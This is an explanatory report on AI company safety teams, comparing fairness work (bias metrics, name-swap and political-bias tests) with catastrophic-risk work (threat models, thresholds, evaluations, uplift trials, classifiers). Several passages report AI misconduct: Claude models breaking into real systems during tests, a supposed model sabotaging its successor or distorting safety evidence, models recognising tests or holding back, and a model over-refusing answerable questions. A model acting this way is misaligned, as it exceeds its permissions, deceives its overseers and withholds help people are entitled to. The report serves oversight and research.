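# Which AI companies have dedicated safety teams, and how fairness teams differ from catastrophic-risk teams

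## What counts as a dedicated AI safety team

An artificial intelligence (AI) safety team is a group within a company whose job is to keep the company's AI systems from causing harm. Companies use the phrase for very different jobs. A firm that sells hiring software may have four people who check whether its tool ranks women below equally qualified men. A lab that trains large language models, the systems behind chatbots, may have forty people who test whether its newest model could help someone make a biological weapon. Both can truthfully say they have a safety team, but the two claims are not equivalent.

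Researchers have not agreed on what "AI safety" means either. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes two meanings in use. Under the broad one, any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems counts, so work on hiring tools and work on biological weapons both qualify. Many safety researchers would probably accept that definition if asked. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that, in practice, people in the field often reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems and treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. They favor the broad meaning, but for now a company can use whichever suits it.

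Governments have also moved between the two meanings. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised that it would look at everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, The Independent reported. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), renamed it the AI Security Institute and told the chair of a parliamentary committee that it would not focus on bias, which other programmes in the department were handling. The *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, also narrowed its scope. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy and copyright, but the next edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covered only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

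### Who trains AI and who only uses it

Whether a company has a safety team means little unless we know what the company does with AI. An AI developer, in the narrow sense, is an organisation that trains AI models. Its engineers run data through a program and adjust the program's internal numbers until it does its task well. Most companies never do this. A bank that rents a chatbot for its help desk, for example, only uses AI. A frontier developer is an AI developer whose models are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing code, translating a contract and answering a chemistry question.

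Other sources define these terms differently, which is one reason why two counts of "AI companies" can disagree. Bengio and colleagues define an AI developer as any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems, which includes a start-up that builds an app on a rented model. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the page of definitions from the European Union's AI Act, mainly distinguishes a "provider", who develops a system and puts it on the market, from a "deployer", who uses one. A firm that has someone else develop a system and then sells it under its own name is also a provider, even if the firm has never trained a model.

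California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Fixed thresholds are easy to apply but quickly become outdated. The legislators evidently expected this, since they told a state agency to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

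Each kind of company should have a different sort of team. A frontier developer makes models whose abilities nobody has measured yet. It can test them before release, retrain them or hold them back, and if it has nobody looking for catastrophic abilities, the companies that use its models are poorly placed to make up for it. A company that trains a small model to score loan applications is also a developer, but its model could reject applicants from one district more often than equally creditworthy applicants from another, so having nobody check for bias is a serious gap. It doesn't need a weapons-testing team, because the model can't explain how to culture a pathogen. The bank with the rented chatbot usually cannot alter the model, but it can decide where to use it, check the results on its own customers, and switch it off. It needs rules and some testing to do this, but hardly needs a research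 group.

These expectations could change. California's legislators wrote in the same law that models from smaller companies, or companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

### Four kinds of team

Most of the groups that companies describe as safety teams do one of four jobs, or some mixture of them.

| Kind of team | What its members do | A typical task |
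|---|---|---|
| Fairness team | Measure and reduce unequal treatment of groups of people by AI systems | Compare how often a hiring tool rejects equally qualified men and women |
| Catastrophic-risk team | Study and reduce the chance that advanced models cause mass harm or escape human control | Test before release whether a model gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon |
| Product-safety team | Keep released products from producing harmful content, and stop day-to-day misuse | Build a filter that blocks requests for fake sexual images of real people |
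| Governance office | Write and enforce the company's internal AI rules and see to legal compliance | Decide whether a department may use face recognition, and keep the record of the decision |

"Mass harm" is vague, but the California law sets a threshold. AGORA's text of the law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Fairness teams handle cases such as a hiring tool that wrongly rejects a hundred thousand people, which falls outside this definition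 however much total harm it does, because the harm comes as many small injustices rather than one event.

The EU's legal term "systemic risk", which applies to the most capable general-purpose models, covers effects on both public safety and fundamental rights. A company could therefore assess discrimination and weapons risks together under EU law, which it would not do under California law.

Outsiders most often confuse product safety with catastrophic risk, since the same engineers may work on both and both concern the same model. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, asks companies to distinguish "immediate product safety", such as filters and defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), from "forward-looking/fundamental research", such as working out what goes on inside a model. This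 division is helpful but does not quite match the table. Testing whether next month's model will help with weapons is catastrophic-risk work on a product's timetable, and the product-safety team may build the filter that later blocks such requests.

Unlike the other three, governance offices mostly write, review and decide, and need not run tests. At a bank, the office might keep a list of approved AI uses. At a frontier developer, it might maintain the safety framework, the company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and rely on the catastrophic-risk team for the measurements.

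Many companies use a single label, "responsible AI", for all of this work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, use it as a "pragmatic umbrella term" for efforts to develop and deploy AI safely, ethically and for society's benefit. They compared 3,555 research papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety, and found that the ethics papers had long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, whereas the safety papers focused mostly on anticipating risks from what models can do. The term is just as broad in industry. For *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), Deng, Balayn and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of company staff, which they had to search for under fairness, transparency, explainability, accountability, privacy and security, accessibility, ethics and safety. A "responsible AI team" might work on any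 of these, so the name alone doesn't show which, and it is weak evidence that anyone at the company tests for catastrophic risk.

### A test for "dedicated"

A safety team can reasonably be counted as dedicated if it has a name, staff whose main job is safety, a stated scope, and output that others can check.

Without a name, people outside the company can't tell whether last year's team still exists. Scope matters because "safety" is ambiguous. A team whose remit is to "ensure our AI is safe" could be any of the four kinds, but one whose remit is to "test all hiring and lending models for unequal error rates" is almost certainly a fairness team.

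The staff requirement reflects how this work used to be done. In the earlier studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, fairness checks typically depended on individual advocates or followed a public scandal, and one study traced some of them to "water cooler conversations". Studies from 2023 onwards more often describe dedicated positions and regular procedures. For some practitioners, writing model documentation now counts towards their key performance indicators, the measures by which an employer judges them, which is a fair sign that the work is part of their main job. Because 106 of the 161 studies used interviews and only nine included participants from Asia, the review is better evidence that this shift has happened in some Western firms than of how far it has gone.

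Requiring checkable output also helps identify companies that mandate safety work without assigning it to qualified people. In a few of the studies, which covered finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination law already applies, Deng and colleagues found organisations that formally required fairness testing but rarely gave it to people with the expertise to do it. Such a company could describe its safety team convincingly on a form but would have more trouble producing a test result. The output need not be public, since a team that studies weapons has good reason to withhold details and an auditor or regulator can check its work. The Future of Life Institute asks companies for a team's name, its mission and scope, and its number of technical staff, which covers the first three parts of the test but not checkable output.

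Three invented companies show how the test works. The first has an AI Ethics Committee made up of the chief lawyer, the head of engineering and six others, which meets once a quarter. It has a name and a written charter, and anyone with access to the minutes can check what it decided. But it fails the test because it has no staff whose main job is safety, so it cannot run safety tests between meetings. If it can veto a launch, it still has more power than many full-time teams, and a report should describe it as a governance body with that power.

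At the second company, a single engineer holds the title "Head of AI Safety", but one person is not a team. The position is worth recording as a dedicated role if the engineer tests models full time, but not if the engineer mostly ships product features and answers safety questions when they come up.

The third company is harder to classify. It has twelve engineers working full time on filters and misuse, one in each of twelve product groups. They report to different product managers and have no common name or remit. The company therefore fails the test for a dedicated team, though it has more people doing safety work than many companies that would pass. The arrangement may suit product safety, because the engineers sit next to the people whose code they need to change. It suits catastrophic risk less well, because a model's ability to help with a weapon doesn't belong to any single product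 and could easily end up as nobody's job. The fairest entry for this company is "no team, twelve staff", since a yes-or-no answer would leave out the staff.

### Counting people

Staff numbers are usually measured in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE equals one person working full time. *Glossaire: Équivalent temps plein (ETP)* (2021), from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, calculates FTE by dividing the hours someone works by the average hours of a full-time worker. Ten engineers who each spend one day of a five-day week on safety therefore have a headcount of ten but an FTE of two. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), a handbook for research statistics, treats headcount and FTE as separate measures of research staff. A company that wants to look serious about safety will naturally prefer to report headcount, the larger figure. The difference is most extreme for the quarterly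 committee, whose eight members spend a combined 96 hours a year at four three-hour meetings, or about 0.05 FTE if a full-time year is about 1,800 hours.

Survey rules also affect reported team sizes. The Future of Life Institute asks for full-time equivalents (FTEs) but tells companies to count each person only once, under their primary team. This prevents double counting, but a researcher who splits the week 60/40 between two teams may be counted as a whole person in one and left out of the other. The question covers only researchers and research engineers, so it excludes lawyers and policy staff in a governance office.

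Job titles are a poor substitute for either measure. Alignment means making a model pursue the aims that its developers and users intend, so an "alignment researcher" may be studying how a future model could deceive its developers, or may be making this year's chatbot follow instructions better, which also helps sell it. Searching by title can also miss people who do fairness work. In the earlier studies in Deng and colleagues' review, if anyone tested for fairness, it was typically the developers who had built the model, and they would not have turned up in a search of the staff directory for "safety", "ethics" or "responsible".

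## What fairness teams do

Fairness teams grew out of findings in the 2010s that computer models treated some groups of people worse than others. In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported that US courts were using a risk score that wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders nearly twice as often as white defendants. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a model for identifying patients who needed extra care underestimated how ill Black patients were. By then technology companies were reacting. Deng and colleagues searched for studies of company staff from 2018 onward, because most technology companies began to engage actively in responsible AI that year.

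A fairness team typically chooses which groups and which harm to study, gathers data on outcomes, measures how they differ between groups, looks for the cause, changes the data or the model, documents what it did, and continues to monitor outcomes. The steps are easiest to follow with a screening model, a program that reads job applications and decides who gets an interview.

### Choosing the harm and finding the data

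The harm from a model that screens job applicants is fairly obvious, because a good applicant loses an interview. It is less obvious which groups to compare. A team that compares men with women, and then Black applicants with white ones, can miss a model that rejects too many Black women. Anti-discrimination law settles part of the question by listing protected characteristics, and some industries have their own rules. Deng and colleagues note that staff in finance have to work with definitions of discrimination specific to lending. Other products need a different definition of harm. For a system that recommends songs or shops, the harm may be that it leaves some musicians or shop owners out of its recommendations.

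The team then needs to know who applied, which group each applicant belongs to, who passed, and who was qualified. Companies often lack the group data because the law or their own privacy rules restrict what they may collect. When a firm sells its tool to others, a customer or another supplier may hold the sensitive data instead.

Finding out who was qualified is even harder, because an employer learns how the people it hired performed but never how the people it rejected would have performed. So the team uses a substitute, such as experienced recruiters' ratings of a sample of applications. If the recruiters were prejudiced, every measurement that relies on their ratings reflects that prejudice.

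### Measuring, with a worked example

The simplest measure compares two groups' selection rates, the share of each group's applicants who pass, by dividing the lower rate by the higher. In 1978 US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection procedure works against a group. Such a ratio is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't by itself prove illegal discrimination.

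Equalised odds is a stricter standard for errors. A model meets it if qualified people have the same chance of passing whichever group they belong to, and the same is true among unqualified people.

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, A and B. Group A has 400 qualified applicants and group B has 200. In both groups, the model passes 60% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones.

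| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants who pass (60%) | 240 | 120 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass (10%) | 60 | 80 |
| Everyone who passes | 300 | 200 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 20% |
| Share of those passing who are qualified | 80% | 60% |

The model satisfies equalised odds because it makes each type of error at the same rate in both groups. But its selection-rate ratio is 20% divided by 30%, or 0.67, so it fails the four-fifths rule.

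Algebra shows that this result isn't specific to these numbers. Let *q* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the pass rate for qualified people and *f* the pass rate for unqualified people. The group's selection rate is *qt* + (1 − *q*)*f*, which rearranges to *f* + *q*(*t* − *f*). If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups, the gap between their selection rates is the difference in *q* times (*t* − *f*), here 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The gap vanishes only if the groups are equally qualified or if *t* equals *f*, in which case the model can't tell qualified applicants from unqualified ones and does no better than random selection. A better model makes the ratio worse, and a perfect one would pass 400 people from A and 200 from B, for a ratio of 0.5.

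The last row of the table shows that a recruiter who meets someone from group A on the interview list has an 80% chance of meeting a qualified person, against 60% for group B. The model is unfair by this measure too, but the recruiter may draw the wrong lesson and start to distrust group B. The company behind the court risk score used a measure of this kind to defend itself, replying to ProPublica that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. ProPublica and the company could both be right, because they were using different measures.

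So the team has to choose, and each option has a drawback. It could lower group B's pass mark until 240 of its members pass, which raises the ratio to 0.8. But an applicant from B would then be more likely to pass than an equally qualified applicant from A, which violates equalised odds. In US hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids employers to use different cut-offs by race or sex.

Or the team could lower the pass mark for everybody. If the model now passes 80% of the qualified and 30% of the unqualified in both groups, 500 people from A and 400 from B get through. The ratio is exactly 0.8 and equalised odds still holds, so the company satisfies both tests. But it now has 900 people to interview instead of 500, and 420 of them are unqualified, up from 140. A company with plenty of interviewers might accept that, but one filling ten posts probably wouldn't.

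Which measure a team should prioritise depends largely on how far it trusts its label for "qualified". Equalised odds compares equally qualified people across groups only if the label is sound. If the label comes from managers who have always underrated group B, a model that repeats their mistakes can still satisfy equalised odds. The selection-rate ratio doesn't use the label, so it will at least flag the disparity. Neither measure means much with small numbers. If 20 people apply from each group and the model passes six from A and four from B, the ratio is again 0.67, and one more pass from B raises it to 0.83.

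In several interview studies from 2021 to 2025 that Deng and colleagues reviewed, staff who wanted to use fairness software did not understand how its measures differed. Balayn and co-authors found in 2023 that many ran every measure in the toolkit and then picked from the results to argue that a model was fair. With three or four measures that can't all agree, someone who does this will usually find one that makes the model look fair.

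### From a number to a repair

The team can't tell from a bad ratio alone what caused it. In the example, group B might have fewer qualified applicants because the company advertises in the wrong places, a problem that changing the model won't fix. Or the model might give higher scores for something such as an unbroken work history, which puts people who took time off to raise children at a disadvantage and may have little to do with the job.

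The 2019 health model is the standard example of why fairness teams look for the causes of bias. Its developers used the cost of each patient's care to measure how ill the patient was. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unsafe at any AUC* that this failed because Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model treated lower spending as a sign of better health. The developers had explicitly worried about bias and still missed the problem. A team that checked only whether the model predicted costs equally well for both groups could also have missed it, because the mistake was choosing to predict cost.

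Once the team has found a cause, it can repair the data, for instance by collecting more examples from a neglected group or replacing a bad label. It can also retrain the model with a penalty for unequal errors, or leave the model unchanged and adjust how its scores are used. Deleting the column for sex, which participants in a 2022 study by Deng tried, mostly doesn't work because other columns still carry the information, for example by listing a women's college or a nine-month gap in employment. Without the column, the team also can't measure the difference between the sexes.

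Most fairness software is used late in development. The best-known free toolkits are Microsoft's Fairlearn, IBM's AIF360 and Google's What-If tool. Deng and colleagues report that few practitioners were familiar with such tools before 2022, but studies since 2023 have found staff using them in daily work and adapting them. The toolkits mainly examine a finished model's predictions and give less help with choosing the data or deciding what to predict, where the health model went wrong.

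A team that skips documentation can't later explain its results. In a field study by Passi and Jackson, included in the review, staff had not properly recorded how they chose their inputs and measures, and their colleagues then struggled to interpret the model's output. Many companies now use model cards, which are short standard descriptions of what a model is for and how it performed in tests. They use similar sheets for datasets. For a screening model, the most useful entry would give the chosen measure, the measures the model fails, and the reason for the choice.

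After release, the team keeps monitoring the model even if it hasn't changed, because the applicants change. A new advertising campaign, for example, can alter who applies within weeks. In recent studies, staff also build internal databases of the complaints and failures that users report.

### How chatbots changed the work

Chatbots write things like cover letters and bedtime stories, which have no single correct version, rather than deciding who passes. Staff in several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found it hard even to define a fair output for a chatbot.

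OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) introduced a way round this. The screening model raises what OpenAI calls third-person fairness, where an institution uses AI to make decisions about other people. A chatbot also raises first-person fairness, which concerns how it treats the user. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the study, describes a counterfactual method in which the researchers keep the request the same, change only the user's name, for example from John to Amanda, and compare the answers. GPT-4o then judges whether the difference reflects a harmful stereotype. Using GPT-4o also let the researchers study patterns in millions of real requests without reading the conversations.

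Answer quality did not depend on the user's name. GPT-4o flagged harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% of cases in some subject areas with older models. The stereotypes were most common in long, open-ended tasks, especially "Write a story". Some differences were hard to classify as harmful. For example, users with female-sounding names more often got stories with female heroes, which some of them may like.

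A rate of 0.1% is low, but it still means about a thousand cases in every million. The figure for gender is more reliable than the one for race, because GPT-4o agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender stereotypes but less often on racial ones. GPT-4o also found fewer racial stereotypes, perhaps because ChatGPT produced fewer or perhaps because GPT-4o was worse at spotting them. The study covered mainly English conversations, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups.

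OpenAI made the test part of its routine checks and was still using it in June 2026. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card*, the document published with that model, staff ran more than 600 prompts with names more common among men or among women. They had picked prompts that drew a lot of bias from an older model, GPT-4o-mini, and that were about ten times harder than ordinary traffic, so they divided the result by ten to estimate the bias in normal use. That step is questionable because prompts that drew a lot of bias from a 2024 model may not be ten times harder than average for a 2026 one, and the card's bias section offers no evidence that they are. The test described in the card compares only male and female names, although the original study also looked at race.

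Companies have also begun to test models for political slant, which extends fairness from demographic groups to political beliefs. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains requests for help with the same issue from opposite political sides, and a model scores well if it helps both sides equally. A model would score badly if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party's health policy and a few bullet points for the other's. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

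Anthropic's researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the tested models, as the grader, which raises concerns about bias. When they checked a sample with GPT-5, the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. That is fairly reassuring about the grader. The comparison between companies is weaker because some models ran with their makers' standing instructions and others without, and these can noticeably change how even-handed a model is. The prompts also dealt mostly with US politics.

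A month earlier, OpenAI had published its own test, which used 500 prompts and measured the answers against the company's rulebook for its models, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*. OpenAI found that GPT-5 was less biased than any of its earlier models, Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported. GPT-5 can be OpenAI's least biased model and still come fifth out of six in Anthropic's ranking, because Anthropic compared it with rival models, not with OpenAI's earlier ones. Each company also chose its own definition of bias, and Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed definition.

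Chatbot tests can give conflicting results, much as the hiring measures do. One common benchmark consists of questions about short scenes. For example, an old man and a young man are in a phone shop, and the question is which of them couldn't work the phone. If the text doesn't say, the right answer is that nobody can tell. If it says the young man couldn't, the right answer is the young man. According to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, Claude's accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 88% to 81% to 72% over recent versions, while the bias scores for Opus 4.8 stayed close to zero. When Opus 4.8 got an answerable question wrong, it had nearly always replied that the answer could not be determined. A model that declines to answer will seldom voice a stereotype, but it is less useful to someone whose question has a clear answer.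 A team that reported only the bias score would miss the drop in accuracy.

Kroll and colleagues object more broadly to relying on such scores. They argue that good results on fairness benchmarks are necessary but describe only one component, while harm depends on the whole system of people, incentives and software around it. When an employer asks a chatbot to rank job applications, for example, the name test measures how the chatbot treats the employer and reveals little about how it treats the applicants. To find that out, someone still has to count which applicants passed.

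### Who does the work inside companies

Deng and colleagues' review also gives the best general picture of the staff. Research on the subject grew from two papers in 2019 to 49 in 2024. In one early study, staff had instructions to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias. As the work moved from lone advocates to dedicated positions, studies began to describe specialised engineers, data scientists, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Smith and co-authors, for example, found fairness specialists who had built their own testing procedures and worked out ways to get past internal resistance.

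Most of this evidence compares different people at different times, so part of the change could come from whom the researchers interviewed. Vaast reduced this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, though this doesn't show that companies had the staff to deal with it.

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that people lack the expertise or training for the work, including some people employed to do it, and more than 120 report that companies give the work lower priority than other AI development. Studies describe responsible AI teams as badly understaffed, and the designers and policy people in them often have little job security. Product teams also tend to set the timetables for fairness staff. In studies by Lancaster and by Smith, this left time for only a superficial check for bias. These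 problems are worse at start-ups than at large firms, because start-ups are trying to survive and rarely have a dedicated team.

Unclear responsibility is another problem. Even where a company requires documentation, it may be unclear who has to write it, and firms that build a product from other companies' models and data can assume that someone else is responsible for addressing bias. Deng and colleagues recommend defined roles, dedicated staff and a clear route for raising concerns, but add that nobody has worked out how a small start-up could afford this.

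The evidence leans heavily towards the United States and Britain, but the review gives conflicting figures. Deng and colleagues count US participants in 130 of the 161 papers (about 80%) in one place, and elsewhere put the US share at 38% and the UK share at 14%. Most of the studies predate the spread of generative AI in companies or don't focus on it, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The findings on staffing and priorities are unflattering to industry, even though five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, which might have made them kinder to it.

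### Which companies have a fairness or responsible AI unit

Several large technology companies set up named units soon after the first findings of bias. Salesforce announced an Office of Ethical and Humane Use in 2018 to guide how the company designs its technology and how customers use it. Microsoft set up its Office of Responsible AI in 2019 to write company-wide rules and review sensitive uses. IBM created an AI Ethics Board, with staff from across the company, to review its policies and products. All three are governance bodies by their stated scope, although fairness is among their concerns. Their staff and remit may have changed by 2026, since companies have closed or merged such teams.

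The free toolkits are evidence that Microsoft, IBM and Google have employed people with expertise in measuring fairness. They are weaker evidence that each company has a standing team that checks its own products, because a research group can publish software that the product groups never use.

Recent evidence from frontier developers is more about fairness tests than fairness teams. OpenAI reported its name test in June 2026. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 included a section on bias and integrity, which covers political even-handedness, the question-answering benchmark and elections. The section is in a chapter on safeguards, along with child safety and mental health, so fairness testing appears to be part of product safety at Anthropic. Outsiders can examine what both companies have published, and somebody at each company evidently does the work. Ten people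 signed the peer-reviewed version of OpenAI's name study, but that doesn't establish that OpenAI has a team with a name, a remit and staff whose main job is fairness. On this evidence, the accurate entry for each company is "documented fairness testing, dedicated fairness team not established".

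## What catastrophic-risk teams do

Catastrophic-risk teams mostly work on events that have never happened, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a chatbot's help. They have to judge the danger from indirect evidence, mainly what a model can do in tests and what people can do with its help. Fairness teams can usually count the harm they study, because it involves people who have already applied for jobs or loans.

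### The harms in view

METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up its own development. Most group chemical weapons with biological ones, and some add loss of control over a model or mass manipulation of the public.

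Few people know how to make a biological or chemical weapon that could kill thousands, and catastrophic-risk teams worry that a model could supply that expertise to people who lack it. Cyberattacks are a more immediate problem. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown security holes in virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks on them, in some cases for under $50 a run. Criminals and spies already use weaker models for this. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign, disrupted by Anthropic in late 2025, in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used the company's coding tool against about thirty organisations.

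Loss of control means that a model acts against its developer's wishes and people can't stop it or undo the damage. Small versions of this have happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, after a mistake in an outside evaluator's set-up let them reach the internet. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that the testers could see what they could do. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

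AI that speeds up its own development is dangerous mainly because other dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone had built safeguards against them. This could happen if models did the work of a whole research lab. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, gives this risk as a reason to track AI research ahead of other fields.

Companies change which harms their frameworks cover. In December 2025 METR listed only cyber, chemical and biological risks for Meta, but by July 2026 Meta had added provisions on loss of control. METR listed cyberattacks among the threats in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, but none of the four capability thresholds in the July 2026 version covers them. Anthropic still tests for cyber abilities and looks for attackers among its users.

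### From a path to harm to a threshold

The work starts with a threat model, a description of how a particular harm could happen. For a new biological weapon, someone would have to design the agent, check that it works, prepare it for use and spread it. The team asks which of these steps stops people today. Anthropic says the main obstacle for a well-funded group would be recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds in all. A model that could replace the specialist would remove that obstacle.

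The threat model for loss of control is different. AI companies use their own models to write code and run experiments, so a model with bad aims could interfere with the training of its successor or distort the evidence about whether either model is safe. The team therefore worries more about what the model can access and who checks its work than about the model's knowledge.

The team then sets a capability threshold, the point at which a model makes enough difference to require stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns new weapons and scarce specialists.

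Companies measure how much a model helps people by comparing it with what they could do anyway, but they use different baselines. OpenAI's framework compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's with a world that has no generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline helps companies detect gradual increases in risk. If a company compared each model only with the previous one, ten small improvements could add up to a large one without any model crossing the threshold.

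Anthropic has an unusually specific threshold for automated AI research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company would also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, fitting two years of normal progress into one, and automation was a plausible cause. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold a year. Doubling the speed would produce a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in one year.

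Most thresholds are vaguer than this. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute want Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numbers tied to risk, which would make it harder for a company to explain away a bad result. But it is hard to find a number that tracks the danger. A model's score on a biology quiz is easy to measure, for example, but a high score is only weak evidence that the model could help someone grow a virus.

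### Testing the model

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could contribute to severe harm. In the least expensive tests, the team gives the model questions written by biology experts and compares its answers with those of human specialists. In other tests, the model carries out a task. When Anthropic assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, it used a public set of biology questions, tested whether the model could automate some of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and ran trials of how much the model helped novices.

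Testers need to draw out a model's full ability, which is known as elicitation. A model that refuses to answer, or lacks a tool that an attacker would give it, will get a low score that doesn't reliably measure the risk. Seven of the twelve companies in METR's comparison commit to elicitation. Nine say when or how often they will test, typically during training, before release and afterwards.

Completing a dangerous task in testing shows that a model can do it. Failing is weaker evidence that it can't, even with good elicitation, because the testers may have prompted the model badly or the model may have held back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that recognises a test could behave well during it and differently elsewhere.

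### Comparing people with and without the model

A model can score high on biology questions even if a beginner couldn't use its answers. To find out whether beginners can, researchers run an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial in a physical laboratory.

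They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

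The trial's main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. The partial results lean towards some benefit. In cell culture, the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues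 pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems likely and a very large one unlikely, at least for these people and these models.

The participants' experience helps explain the gap between quiz scores and laboratory work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show how to do the physical steps. The models also often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents for one of the tasks, errors that a novice would struggle to notice.

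The models in the trial are now old. When it began in June 2025, participants had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI models such as o3 and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 joined on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, in the final week. The results therefore don't cover later models such as Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. They also don't cover AI tools built specially for biology. Participants had a stocked laboratory, so the trial didn't test whether AI helps people obtain materials. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

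The trial took eight weeks to run and the results took another six months to come out, by which time the companies had moved on to newer models. This delay is a problem for the method, because a catastrophic-risk team that waited for this kind of evidence before each release would always be judging the previous generation of models.

### Choosing safeguards and checking that they hold

Once a model reaches a threshold, or comes close enough that nobody can rule it out, the team must decide how to respond. For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. Trusted users, such as some scientists, can get exemptions. The company also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers. It protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could run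 the model without the classifiers.

The team then needs to know whether the safeguards work, but rare failures are hard to rule out. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous advice and every one fails. A model that gives a dangerous answer in 1% of attempts would still pass this test about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The testers can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but they can't rule out lower rates.

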